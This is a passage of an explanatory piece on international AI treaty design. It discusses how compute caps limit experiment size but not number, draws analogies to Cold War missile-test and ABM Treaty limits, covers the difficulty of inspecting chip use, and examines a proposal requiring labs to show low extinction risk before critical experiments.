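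The rule also limits the size of experiments but not their number. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week for an experiment of the maximum size, but a data centre with 10,000 of them could finish one in about 17 minutes and run 31,000 in a year. A laboratory could use these experiments to test thousands of small ideas and combine the best. The American proposal of March 1977 dealt with the same problem in missile testing by capping the number of test flights, and an AI treaty would need a yearly limit on each laboratory's total computing operations. The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem. Its definition of a training run includes large searches that train many versions of a model, so a developer could not always count each version separately.

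ABM Treaty negotiators restricted work only once it left the laboratory because outsiders could not see what happened inside. AI experiments have no similar boundary, since the largest and smallest runs use the same chips in the same building. Inspectors would have to monitor how the chips were being used, and Scher described research on ways to do that as at an early stage.

In *Taking control*, a companion to the compute-cap treaty, Miotti (2023) proposed a softer version that would require companies to show that the risk of human extinction was below an acceptable level before they ran critical experiments. This would let useful large experiments continue. But developers cannot yet predict what a new model will do, which is the problem that led Scher and colleagues to cap operations instead of abilities. Until that changes, a regulator would have to refuse nearly every application or approve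 some on weak evidence.
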